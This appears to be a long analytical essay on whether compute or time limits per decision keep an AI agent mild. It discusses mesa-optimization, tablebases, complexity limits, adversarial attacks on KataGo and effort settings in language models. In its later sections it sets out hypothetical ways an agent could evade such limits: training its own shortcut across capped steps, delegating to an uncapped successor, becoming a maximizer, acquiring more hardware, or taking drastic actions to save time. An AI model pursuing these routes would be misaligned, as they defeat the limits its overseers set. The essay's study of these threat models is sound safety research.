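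Interventions support this account. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still lowered it by 41.3 per cent. When the researchers cut the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 levels.

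### Does look-ahead count as search?

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a learned system that itself searches for outputs or plans that do well by a goal it represents internally. Training is also an optimizer, so in this case one optimizer has produced another. The main worry is that the internal goal might differ from the training goal but lead to much the same behaviour during training.

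Taufeeque and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that their Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer. They also found a small mismatch between its goal and the reward. The reward drops by 0.1 points with each step, which favours short routes, but the numbers in the route channels don't record a route's length. The network usually picks a short route only because that route connects a box to a target sooner. They used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

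Whether the argument succeeds depends on how much the definition demands:

| Property | Requirement | Leela's policy network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | Representations of future moves affect the present choice | Strong evidence in hard puzzles | Strong evidence |
| Search | The system generates several full or partial plans, evaluates their outcomes and picks the best | Jenner and colleagues didn't test for it | Routes compete, but without a clear score for their outcomes |
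| Mesa-optimization | The search serves a goal that the system represents internally | No direct evidence | Taufeeque and colleagues claim it |

The search requirement comes from the 2024 Sokoban study. A strict reading would exclude the Sokoban network, because the winning route may be the one that connected first. A looser reading seems more useful for measuring effort. On levels it has never seen, the network generates alternatives, removes those that fail and keeps one that works. It can therefore solve a new problem by working out consequences, even if it never compares two explicit scores.

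In his essay on direct and amortized optimization, Millidge thought amortized training could create a direct optimizer inside the learned function, which is known as mesa-optimization, because solving a problem directly is sometimes the best way to predict its answer. He expected the architecture to be the main obstacle. A standard network has a fixed number of layers, no loops and no support for the branching that a tree search needs, so he thought a powerful optimizer would be hard to fit into one pass. He thought one could fit more easily across several passes, for example when a language model writes text and reads it again.

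One commenter replied that Millidge was too confident, because nobody knows what architecture direct optimization requires and networks without loops can compute a very wide range of functions. The commenter also argued that language models imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest something close to search within a pass. Another commenter countered that such large-scale training could produce rules of thumb that lead to goal-directed behaviour without any internal search.

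The later experiments support parts of both positions. Leela's network has no loops, yet it looks ahead, so some form of planning is possible in a single pass without them. But looking three moves ahead along one line falls far short of the powerful optimizer that Millidge had in mind. The Sokoban network comes closer to search, and it has the loops and memory that he thought would help. It extends many routes across the board in parallel, so it doesn't need a branching tree.

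The reply about language models is weaker evidence, because a model could imitate well under either hypothesis. In the tests on star-shaped graphs, language models did trace paths within a single forward pass, but only short ones.

### What interpretability could add to a FLOP count

Interpretability research, which studies what a network's weights and activations compute, could describe what a forward pass accomplishes. Two networks might use the same number of FLOP even though only one represents its actions far in advance. In the Sokoban network, a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Researchers could also check whether a network compares alternatives and what goal decides between them. An effort measure that used this information could give the two networks different scores.

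So far, nobody has used such findings to measure how much search a network does. Activation patching can show that information about h4 matters for the move to g6, but not how many continuations the layers examined or rejected. In the 2024 Sokoban study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no correlation between the benefit of extra computation and the number of positions that the path-finding algorithm A* had to examine. The network apparently works so differently from A* that this number is a poor measure of how much computation the network needs. The Leela table avoids this problem by measuring how much external search a policy needs to reach the right move, but this measures what is missing from the output rather than what the layers have already done.

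Failing to find search is also weak evidence that a network doesn't search. A probe detects only what researchers train it to detect, and the Leela researchers began with a guess that information about a future move is stored at the squares involved. Even in the small Sokoban network, 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained. In 2024, its researchers concluded with low confidence that it did not search explicitly, partly because they couldn't find a value for each plan. A year later, after a closer study of the same network, several of them called it a mesa-optimizer.

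## What can training not store?

If the set of situations is small enough, a system can store the right answer to each one. Chess programmers have done this with endgame tablebases, which give the result, with perfect play, of every legal position with up to a certain number of pieces. A program that uses a tablebase doesn't need to search these positions. It looks up the position after each legal move and picks a move with the best result, so its amortization gap is zero.

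### Perfect play from a table

Programmers build tablebases backwards, starting with the positions in which a player is checkmated. A position is a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The program applies these two rules repeatedly until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws.

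Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first full seven-piece tablebase in 2018. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess website Lichess, reports that the work took five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. The tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. In one of these positions, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. No program could find such a win by searching forward during a game, so stored results can solve some problems that direct optimization cannot.

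An eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90, to 3.8 × 10¹⁶. According to Lichess' *Op1*, full eight-piece tables are not expected soon, but Marc Bourzutschky has built a partial set of about 69 terabytes. It covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn on the same file block each other's path to promotion. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position, so he could solve this subset without the rest. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports that one win in the subset takes 584 moves. The subset contains 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

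A table of every legal chess position would be far too large to store. Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, estimated this number from a random sample of two million candidate positions, each of which he and others classified as legal or illegal. At 0.35 bits per position, the table would take about 2 × 10⁴³ bytes, or 10³⁰ times as much space as the seven-piece tables. The count includes many strange positions with several promoted pieces. Gourion proved an upper bound of 4 × 10³⁷ for arrangements without promoted pieces, which is still about 10²³ times the number of positions in the seven-piece tables.

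A network takes much less space. At four bytes per weight, the 270M-parameter ChessBench model takes up about one gigabyte and can evaluate any legal position, but it makes mistakes. Whether a policy of feasible size could avoid these mistakes depends on how much structure the problem has.

### Universal plans

AI researchers argued about a similar question in the 1980s. A conventional planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed working out in advance what a robot should do in every state it might meet. The robot then only has to recognize its state, even after someone interferes with its work. Schoppers argued that one universal plan could compactly represent every conventional plan.

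In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) objected that a table listing an action for every situation would generally grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, even if building it took no work. He concluded that an agent needs to do some reasoning when it acts.

His objection rests on a counting argument. Suppose that n yes-or-no facts describe a state and the robot always chooses between two actions. There are 2ⁿ states, so a complete table of actions needs 2ⁿ bits, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible plans. With n = 20, the table has 1,048,576 bits, and fewer than one in 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ of the possible plans can be described in a million bits. With n = 100, almost every plan needs about 10³⁰ bits.

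The argument is valid, but almost all the plans it counts are random lists of actions that nobody would want a robot to follow. Schoppers replied that planning problems have structure, so the useful plans may be among the rare short ones. David Chapman's reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake*, described a program, Blockhead, that efficiently solved the "fruitcake problem", which Ginsberg had presented as infeasible for universal plans. A trained policy network only approximates a universal plan, and Ginsberg noted that several researchers expected to have no more than an approximation.

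### Problems that stay hard after preprocessing

A counting argument shows that some plans have no short form, but it doesn't identify them. Specific examples come from research on knowledge compilation, which aims to translate a body of knowledge, once and in advance, into a form that makes later questions quick to answer.

In the 1990s, Marco Cadoli, Francesco Donini, Paolo Liberatore and Marco Schaerf developed a theory of which problems such preprocessing can make easy. They divided a problem into a fixed part, known in advance, and a varying part, which arrives later. For a trained agent, the fixed part might be the rules of its environment, and the varying part the situation it faces. The theory allows preprocessing to take any amount of time, though a measure of effort need not. The result of preprocessing must have polynomial size, and each later answer must take polynomial time.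 Polynomial means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³, whereas 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every such power.

Suppose the fixed part is a set of logical rules about n yes-or-no variables. If each question asks only whether one variable must be true or must be false, there are 2n questions, and a short table can hold all the answers. If a question can ask whether at least one of several such statements must hold, there are about 3ⁿ questions, too many for a table. Cadoli and colleagues' theory implies that no other compiled form will work either, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

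The proof encodes every possible puzzle in one set of rules. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 million possible constraints of the form "at least one of these three statements is true". The rules include all of them, each with its own switch, and a constraint applies only when its switch is on. After preprocessing, we can test whether a particular puzzle has a solution by checking whether the switches for its constraints can all be on together. The rules are the same for every puzzle of this size, so the preprocessing can't be tailored to any one of them.

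### The Karp–Lipton theorem

Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is called the satisfiability problem. It belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is also NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. All known methods take exponential time on the hardest puzzles.

Most theorists believe that no single program solves every puzzle in polynomial time. That doesn't rule out a separate set of weights for each puzzle size that makes every puzzle of that size easy, even if finding those weights would take longer than the age of the universe. In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed that the existence of such weights would have a surprising consequence.

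Suppose that for every size n, some polynomial-size network with limited-precision weights solves every puzzle of that size in one pass. Karp and Lipton's theorem then implies that the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The hierarchy sorts problems by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". A first-level question is whether there is a key that opens a given lock. A second-level question is whether there is a lock that withstands every key. Each further level adds another alternation. Theorists generally believe that each level contains problems harder than any in the level below.

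The proof turns one kind of second-level question into another. An example of the first kind is "For every lock, is there a key that opens it?" Finding a key for a single lock is a satisfiability puzzle. A network that decides whether such puzzles have solutions can be used to build a key one notch at a time, by checking at each notch whether the key can still be completed. If small perfect networks exist, the original question is equivalent to "Is there a network that finds a working key for every lock?" A faulty network can't produce a false yes to this new question, because anyone can try its keys in the locks.

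The original question began with "for every", and the new one begins with "there is". If theorists can always make this exchange, they can merge neighbouring steps in a longer chain of alternations until only two levels are left. Problems with hundreds of alternations would then be no harder than problems with two. Nobody has proved that this can't happen, but most theorists find it very hard to believe.

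*On the Size of Reactive Plans* applies similar reasoning to Schoppers's proposal. Universal plans that have polynomial size and run in polynomial time can't satisfy even a weak standard of completeness unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. If either restriction is dropped, complete plans become trivial to construct, because the robot can use a full table when space is unlimited or a short search program when time is unlimited.

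The theorem applies to short searches as well as forward passes, because a polynomial-time search with polynomial-sized stored data couldn't solve every puzzle either. It is therefore a strong reason to doubt that training could replace every exponentially long search, but it doesn't show that training can't replace a short one.

### Typical cases

These results concern the worst case. A network that failed on one puzzle in a trillion wouldn't meet the conditions of the theorem, though it might be good enough for almost any purpose. Training only has to produce good performance on the situations that tend to come up.

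Typical cases are often much easier than the worst. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on what complexity theory implies for AI, gives several examples. Engineers routinely use satisfiability solvers in computer security and proof checking. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, is also hard in the worst case, but researchers have solved it exactly for up to 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05 per cent of the optimum. These programs search after they receive the problem, so their success shows that practical problems have structure an algorithm can use, but not that a forward pass could use it equally well.

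Some problems have solutions that are hard to store in trained weights, even in typical cases. Suppose a computer stores a six-digit code only in scrambled form, after mixing it with a random number called a salt. Someone who has the scrambled code and the salt can always recover the original in at most a million tries. Without a salt, one table with a million entries would give the answer at once for every user. With a 128-bit salt, the table would need about 3.4 × 10⁴⁴ entries. A network would need some pattern to compress this table, and cryptographers design scrambling functions so that nobody can find one. As far as anyone knows, training would therefore help very little with this search.

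Other tasks are hard to do in one pass because they take many steps in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that circuits of a fixed depth can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Most theorists doubt that such circuits can perform every polynomial-time computation, because in some computations each step seems to need the result of the one before. The failures on nested arithmetic and long graph paths are consistent with this suspected limit.

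### Unfamiliar situations

A network can also fail on a problem whose solution it could easily store, because its training contained nothing similar enough. In his essay for Conjecture, Millidge argued that an amortized agent's ability outside its training distribution depends entirely on how well its network generalizes. A direct optimizer with enough compute can act as differently from its past behavior as the problem requires. With unlimited compute, it finds the best solution to the problem, while an amortized optimizer predicts the solutions in its data as well as possible.

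Millidge's example is a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem. Its training data contain no such book, so improving the model would only make it better at writing what present-day authors might imagine. This limit is less strict when training generates its own data and the data keep improving, as with AlphaZero. But AlphaZero's network still learns only from positions reached in its own games.

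Go programs are a good test of the claim because they are far stronger than people yet have a serious weakness in unusual positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo's own training. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

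The adversary loses to amateurs at Go, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

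More search helped KataGo, but it didn't solve the problem:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3 per cent is too large for that. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Adding more search probably helps so slowly because the search relies on the same network. If the value network evaluates the ring wrongly in every position the search reaches, the search detects the danger only when it gets close to the capture. A program that searches with trained networks can therefore repeat the networks' errors.

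In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of games against the new version when that version used 4,096 simulations per move, and 7 of 40 games when it used 100,000.

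Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: a later KataGo network with more of this special training, nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender against each other, and a transformer in place of KataGo's type of network. Newly trained attackers beat all three, winning between 42 and 78 per cent of games even when the defenders used 65,536 simulations per move. Most of the successful attacks still involved a ring, with small differences in its size or in the stones inside it. People find all these variants about equally easy to answer, but a defender that had learned to deal with one often failed against the next.

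This is good evidence for Millidge's claim, because the networks had learned answers to particular attacks without learning the general idea. But the ChessBench models met new positions in almost every game and still played well, so networks don't fail whenever a position is new. The attackers used a great deal of compute to find the Go positions, which were far from a random sample of unfamiliar ones. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

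### Where a limit on search takes effect

Limiting compute per decision can greatly weaken play in such positions. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers won 81 per cent of games against the defender from the nine-round experiment when the defender used 512 simulations per move, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. A limit of 512 simulations would do much less harm in ordinary games, since Tseng and colleagues estimate that a comparable KataGo network needs only 64 simulations per move to play better than any human.

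An agent whose stored optimization fails has to find its answer when it makes the decision, so a limit on per-decision compute does constrain it. In the six-digit example, an agent that can make only 1,000 tries has one chance in 1,000 of finding the code, however long it trained. The salt makes this limit permanent because the result of one search is useless for the next. In Go, training can store what a search or an opponent has revealed, and KataGo's developer used training this way against the first ring attack. The updated program then needed very little search against that attack, so the limit would no longer have constrained it there.

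## Would a limit on compute per decision keep an agent mild?

A limit on compute per decision makes an agent with fixed weights weaker, but it doesn't reliably keep the agent mild. Researchers who proposed effort limits mostly had in mind an agent that starts planning when it receives a task. Training can do much of that planning beforehand, and a capable agent may find ways to do the rest outside the limit.

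### Capping the search

Taylor et al. (2016) described the problem of mild optimization in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted a way to make an AI system "not try so hard". Many AI systems of the time were mild only because they lacked the resources to optimize harder, and Taylor et al. expected this to change as systems improved.

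Machine learning researchers often discourage unwanted behaviour by adding a penalty to the training objective. Taylor et al. saw no clear way to penalize excessive optimization, because it wasn't clear how to measure optimization. The closest existing method was to cap it, as game designers often do when they limit how far ahead a chess program may search so that people can enjoy playing against it. Taylor et al. thought designers did this because the real goal, to challenge the player but not too much, is hard to specify.

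A cap on per-decision compute stops an agent from searching for long, but the agent can still find an extreme plan early. Taylor et al. made this point about agents that accept any plan with a high enough chance of success. If such an agent is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent probability, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible. That plan meets the requirement and takes very little search to find.

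### Charging for time

A cap also requires designers to know in advance how much effort a task deserves. An alternative proposal lets the agent decide how long to work but charges it for the time. The agent maximizes

U(T) − λT

U(T) scores the state of the world at a single time T, and λ is the price of time. The agent chooses T along with its plan. The score must have a lower bound U_min and an upper bound U_max. An agent that works until T can get at most U_max − λT, while one that stops at once gets at least U_min, so the agent never works beyond

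T_max = (U_max − U_min) / λ

Suppose U is 1 if the car is pink at time T and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.01 per hour. The agent then never works for more than 100 hours, and it would usually stop much sooner. If it has a 0.999 chance of success after five hours and could raise this to 0.9999 by spending ten more hours on guards and cameras, the extra work would increase expected U by 0.0009 but increase the penalty by 0.1, so the agent would not do it.

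Critics objected that the agent still looks for the best combination of plan and finishing time, so its internal search isn't mild. The charge also rewards haste. If a factory needs a few weeks to get the parts for a widget through normal channels, the agent might do better by seizing nuclear weapons and threatening the world until everyone at the factory works without rest. The guards were too slow to be worthwhile, but the charge makes a drastic plan more attractive if it saves time.

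The agent may also keep acting after T. If it isn't sure whether T has passed, it will act as if it hasn't, because its actions affect its score only in that case. The proposal therefore adds a reward for being switched off at T. To stop the agent from leaving a successor behind, the proposal counts it as switched off only if a person shown the world at T would agree that the agent and all its successors are off. Time was an attractive measure because it required no understanding of human judgement, but this condition does require it.

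### Charging for computation

Designers could instead charge the agent for its own thinking. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* works out a simple case. An agent draws plans at random, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and pays c for each draw. It can stop at any time and use the best plan so far. If that plan has score b, another draw beats it with probability 1 − b and improves on it by (1 − b)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (1 − b)²/2, and the agent should stop when this is no larger than c:

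b ≥ 1 − √(2c)

At c = 0.02, the agent accepts any plan that scores at least 0.8. It behaves like a satisficer, an agent that accepts any result above a threshold, but it is still maximizing its expected score minus the penalty for searching. It may therefore have less reason than an ordinary satisficer to change how it makes decisions.

Training changes the result because it improves the plans the agent draws. Suppose that a trained policy proposes only plans with scores between 0.9 and 1, again spread evenly. The expected gain from another draw becomes (1 − b)²/0.2. With the same charge of 0.02 per draw, the two agents compare as follows:

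| | Untrained proposals | Trained proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | 0 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Lowest score the agent accepts | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Average number of draws | 5 | 1.6 |
| Average score of the chosen plan | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The trained agent incurs about a third of the penalty for search and produces a more strongly optimized plan. If the highest-scoring plans are the ones with guards and spare cars, the penalty does less to prevent them after training than before. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* leaves the role of training compute open.

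A penalty on computation during training has a different effect. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) describes reinforcement learning agents that are shown how much computation they use, alongside the usual reward, and have extra actions for changing that amount. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* in effect applies a small penalty to each token of a language model's reasoning, to shorten the reasoning while keeping it accurate. This work succeeds when an agent does equally well with less computation. The TRAAC method described earlier made a small model's reasoning 37 per cent shorter while its accuracy rose. The model would count as milder on a token-based measure of effort, even though it had become better at its task.

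A penalty used in training may also fail to become part of the agent's goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) raised this risk for mesa-optimizers. A model trained with a penalty for length might learn to save effort only where the penalty applied. It might also learn to habitually stop early, even when its user wants it to continue.

### Limits on a policy that is already trained

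Capping a single agent's compute clearly weakens it. The chess programs discussed earlier lost between 440 and 693 Elo points when they played without tree search. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a similar pattern in present-day AI agents, which can solve harder tasks when the cap on their compute is raised.

A cap on compute per move is a poor guide to how well an agent will play, because agents differ in what they can do within it. Under a cap of 10 billion FLOP per move, Leela-CF could run its policy network once, which gives it a rating of 2374. AlphaZero could run about five simulations, and its rating would probably be much closer to the 1777 of its policy network alone than to the 2470 it reaches with 400 simulations. The 270M ChessBench model, rated 2299, couldn't complete even one forward pass. These ratings come from different tournaments,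 but the methods are similar enough to support this comparison.

A time penalty has the same weakness if the clock starts with the task. AlphaZero trained for nine hours before it played its match games, and none of those hours would count. Starting the clock earlier wouldn't help. If training took time T₀, the finished agent would maximize

U(T) − λ(T + T₀)

Since λT₀ is the same for every plan the agent could choose now, subtracting it doesn't change which plan is best. A penalty for past training could influence a developer who is deciding how long to train, but it can't restrain the trained agent.

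The time penalty has one advantage over a compute cap here, because it applies to carrying out a plan as well as finding it. It therefore discourages slow plans even when the agent learned them in training. In the example above, posting guards for ten hours incurs a penalty of 0.1 whether the agent found the idea by search or had it stored in its weights. A compute cap would hardly affect a stored plan, because recalling it takes one forward pass.

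### An agent that prepares its own shortcut

So far, a developer has done the training before the agent had a task. An agent that can store information between decisions could also do the training itself. Suppose its cap is 10⁷ FLOP per decision, but the search it would otherwise run takes 10⁹. As in the break-even example, it could use 10¹⁵ FLOP to train a network that gives equally good answers for 10⁶ FLOP each. It could split this training into 100 million steps of 10⁷ FLOP and count each step as one decision. At 100 decisions per second, the training would take about 12 days, and the agent would never exceed its cap.

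A penalty on total compute would discourage this if the task were short. The training would save more compute than it used only after about a million decisions, so an agent that expected to make a thousand would have no reason to start. An agent that expected to make a billion would still have a reason to train. A designer could also freeze the agent's weights and take away its memory, but then the agent couldn't do many useful tasks.

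Delegation can use even less of the agent's own compute. The agent may need only a few lines of text to start a training run on someone else's computers or ask another AI system to solve the problem. One requirement in the literature on mild optimization is that building a second agent that optimizes hard doesn't count as a mild solution, however little effort the first agent spends. Optimization done by anything the agent creates should count toward the agent's total. A second agent that is also mild could be acceptable.

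This demand is hard to turn into a rule, because agents set up processes in the world all the time. Even a thermostat keeps a room at a chosen temperature after its installer has left, which is a weak kind of optimization. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* points out a related problem with responsibility. Thinking that the agent hands to a successor should count against the agent, but not all the thinking that people will do in a future it has influenced. Nobody has given a definition that separates the two.

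Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that an agent which is content with a modest result may still want a successor that isn't. A maximizer in the satisficer's position would get at least as much expected utility:

E(U, if a maximizer of U acts) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U acts)

Becoming a maximizer is therefore one way to reach the threshold. For an agent that can rewrite itself, doing so may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

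A commenter gave an example in which the satisficer has to change. The agent's target is an expected 9 paperclips, and it is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8. If it wins, it can accept 9 or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so its expected number before the toss is only 8.5. A maximizer would refuse them, which raises the expected number to 9. The agent can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximizer before the coin lands, or by committing to act like one.

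Other commenters replied that an agent whose expected result is already above its threshold has no reason to change. They also noted that the example depends on the definition, since an agent that places no value on a tenth paperclip gains nothing by becoming a maximizer. Armstrong agreed that the dispute was partly about words, because such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded goal. His argument shows that a satisficer could create a maximizer, but not that every satisficer will. A compute cap adds another motive to create one, because a plan that is too long to work out under the cap may be easy to hand to an uncapped successor.

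*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* offers a partial defence. Before its first attempt to delegate, the agent is still penalised for thinking, so it tends to take the first plan that is good enough. If most such plans don't involve delegation, it will probably choose a harmless one. A leaky penalty may therefore give some protection against its own evasion. But that protection has to hold at every step. If the agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping the penalty at each step, its chance of still being under it is 37 per cent after 1,000 steps and below 1 per cent after 5,000. One escape may be enough to end the mild behaviour, since an agent that is no longer penalised for thinking goes back to searching as hard as it can. A partial escape also makes later ones more likely, so the change in behaviour could be sudden.

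A penalty on physical time is harder to avoid by delegating work than a penalty on the agent's own operations, because time passes no matter who does the work. This is the main reason for measuring time in hours instead of computing steps. Parallel hardware weakens this protection. A computation of 10¹⁵ FLOP takes 1,000 seconds on a machine that performs 10¹² FLOP per second, but if the work divides evenly, a thousand such machines finish it in one second. The time penalty falls a thousandfold while the amount of optimization stays the same, so the agent has a reason to acquire more computers.

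Taylor et al. treated a system's incentive to modify itself or outsource computation as a separate research problem, and they knew of no general method for removing it. If researchers could build systems without this incentive, an effort limit would be much more useful, because designers might be able to tune a system's capabilities until it could achieve only good-enough results.

### Are trained policies safer anyway?

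Millidge drew a more hopeful conclusion from stored optimization. In his essay for Conjecture, he argued that a trained policy repeats and generalizes behaviour that earned reward in training, rather than pursuing reward when it acts. If the training data make unsafe behaviour very unlikely, extra compute should make the policy safer, because the policy would model those data more accurately. The main danger is then that the policy generalizes wrongly. He also expected the returns on compute to diminish predictably, which would make sudden jumps in ability from little data much less likely than with a planner.

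If Millidge is right, a limit on search could make an agent safer even though it doesn't change the weights. The agent would have to rely on its trained behaviour, which developers can study in advance, and would be less able to work out something new. Millidge thought that advanced AI would probably combine amortized optimization with some search and rely mostly on the former, as people seem to, but he was highly uncertain about this.

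Several readers disputed the safety claim. One replied that any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution, so fitting that description doesn't make an agent benign. The problem becomes getting the right data. A data set showing exactly how a very capable AI should behave would solve it, but nobody has one.

Another objection concerns agents that generate their own data. With enough compute, a reinforcement learning agent will try nearly everything during training, including unwanted strategies that score well, and its policy will learn them. Removing those strategies from the data could be as hard as removing them from a planner's search. This objection seems stronger than the first for agents like AlphaZero, whose training data come from search.

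A third reader asked why errors in unfamiliar situations should be predictable. Scaling laws describe performance on data similar to the training data, and nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations an agent might meet. The attacks on KataGo support this doubt.

The argument also covers only the policy, and people can build planners around a policy. AutoGPT, an early example, let a language model set itself subtasks and work through them in a loop. A limit on each forward pass wouldn't affect such a loop, but a limit on the whole task would.

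Millidge's argument is fairly convincing for a policy that imitates mild behaviour. A network trained on recordings of people painting cars would probably paint the car and stop, with or without a compute limit. The argument is much weaker for a policy trained by reward over millions of simulated tasks. If posting guards raised the success rate in those simulations, training would have reinforced that behaviour, and the policy would continue it without any search.

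### Effort settings in current models

Developers now sell language models with a kind of effort limit. The user picks a setting, such as low, medium or high, which influences how much reasoning the model writes. If training replaces this reasoning, a newer model at low effort should match an older one from the same developer at high effort.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, offers a rough test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's results at six settings and in two harnesses (software that connects a model to a test). The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

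| Effort setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Total cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Total cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

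OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored higher at every setting. If 7.8 per cent was close to Sol's best score at any setting, Astra at low effort beat Sol at high effort.

The harness makes this comparison unreliable. In Sol's official test, it discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing old context roughly tripled Sol's score at max effort, with fewer output tokens. Three times 7.8 is about 23, which is higher than Astra's score at low effort in the Standard harness but lower than its score with reasoning off. This estimate is rough, because a different harness or set of puzzles could change the ratio.

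The effort settings are also a poor measure of effort. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as at low effort. The run with no reasoning cost almost twice as much as the run at max effort, presumably because a model that thinks less before each action needs more actions. The Sokoban network similarly gained time by walking in circles. A limit on each decision can therefore increase the total effort spent on a task. Dollar costs are only a rough guide to compute, since they depend on prices, and the two models may differ in size.

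Broader tests show the same pattern with smaller differences. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) plots scores on a combined index against cost per task. Across their reasoning settings, all three GPT-5.6 models improved on GPT-5.5's best trade-offs between score and cost. When the models came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Sol used about 15,000 output tokens per task at max effort, compared with 16,000 for GPT-5.5. A token limit just high enough for GPT-5.5's answers would also have allowed Sol's.

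Lowering the setting may also weaken a model very little. By OpenAI's own figures, Sol scored 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 13.1 points. At medium effort Sol still led by 11.4 points, only 1.7 points less. This fits the pattern in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, where a model's gains typically level off as it thinks for longer. A limit set where the gains have leveled off would save compute without making the model much weaker.

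All of these tests measure ability, which is only indirectly related to mildness. A model that succeeds at low effort gets the same score whether its plan was modest or extreme. Taylor et al. suggested a more direct test, in which researchers use a series of Atari-like games with exploitable bugs and look for agent designs that score well without using the bugs. Running one model through such games at every effort setting would show whether it uses fewer exploits when it reasons less, or whether it already learned the exploits in training.

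## Must a measure of effort count training compute?

AlphaZero's policy network can choose a move in one forward pass only because of trillions of earlier simulations. An effort measure could include those simulations because the move depends on them, or exclude them because they are finished and do no further optimization on the present choice. It could also ignore compute and record how small a set of actions or outcomes the agent aims for. Most of the arguments come from people trying to define intelligence, computer security or rationality, few of whom had effort limits in mind.

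### The case for counting preparation

If only per-decision compute counts, a program with an endgame tablebase plays the endgames it covers perfectly with almost no effort, although building the tables took two machines five months. By the same measure, any agent would look mild if its developer had done enough work in advance.

Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher suggest that memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth could measure an AI system's intelligence. He objected in *Optimization* (2008) that these are costs, and that intelligence is closer to what a system achieves divided by the resources it uses. He wrote that one might instead measure how much earlier optimization it takes to get the same result with equal or fewer resources, which would take training into account. A reader pointed out that costs must be counted somewhere, because if nobody counts evaluations, time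 or resources, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

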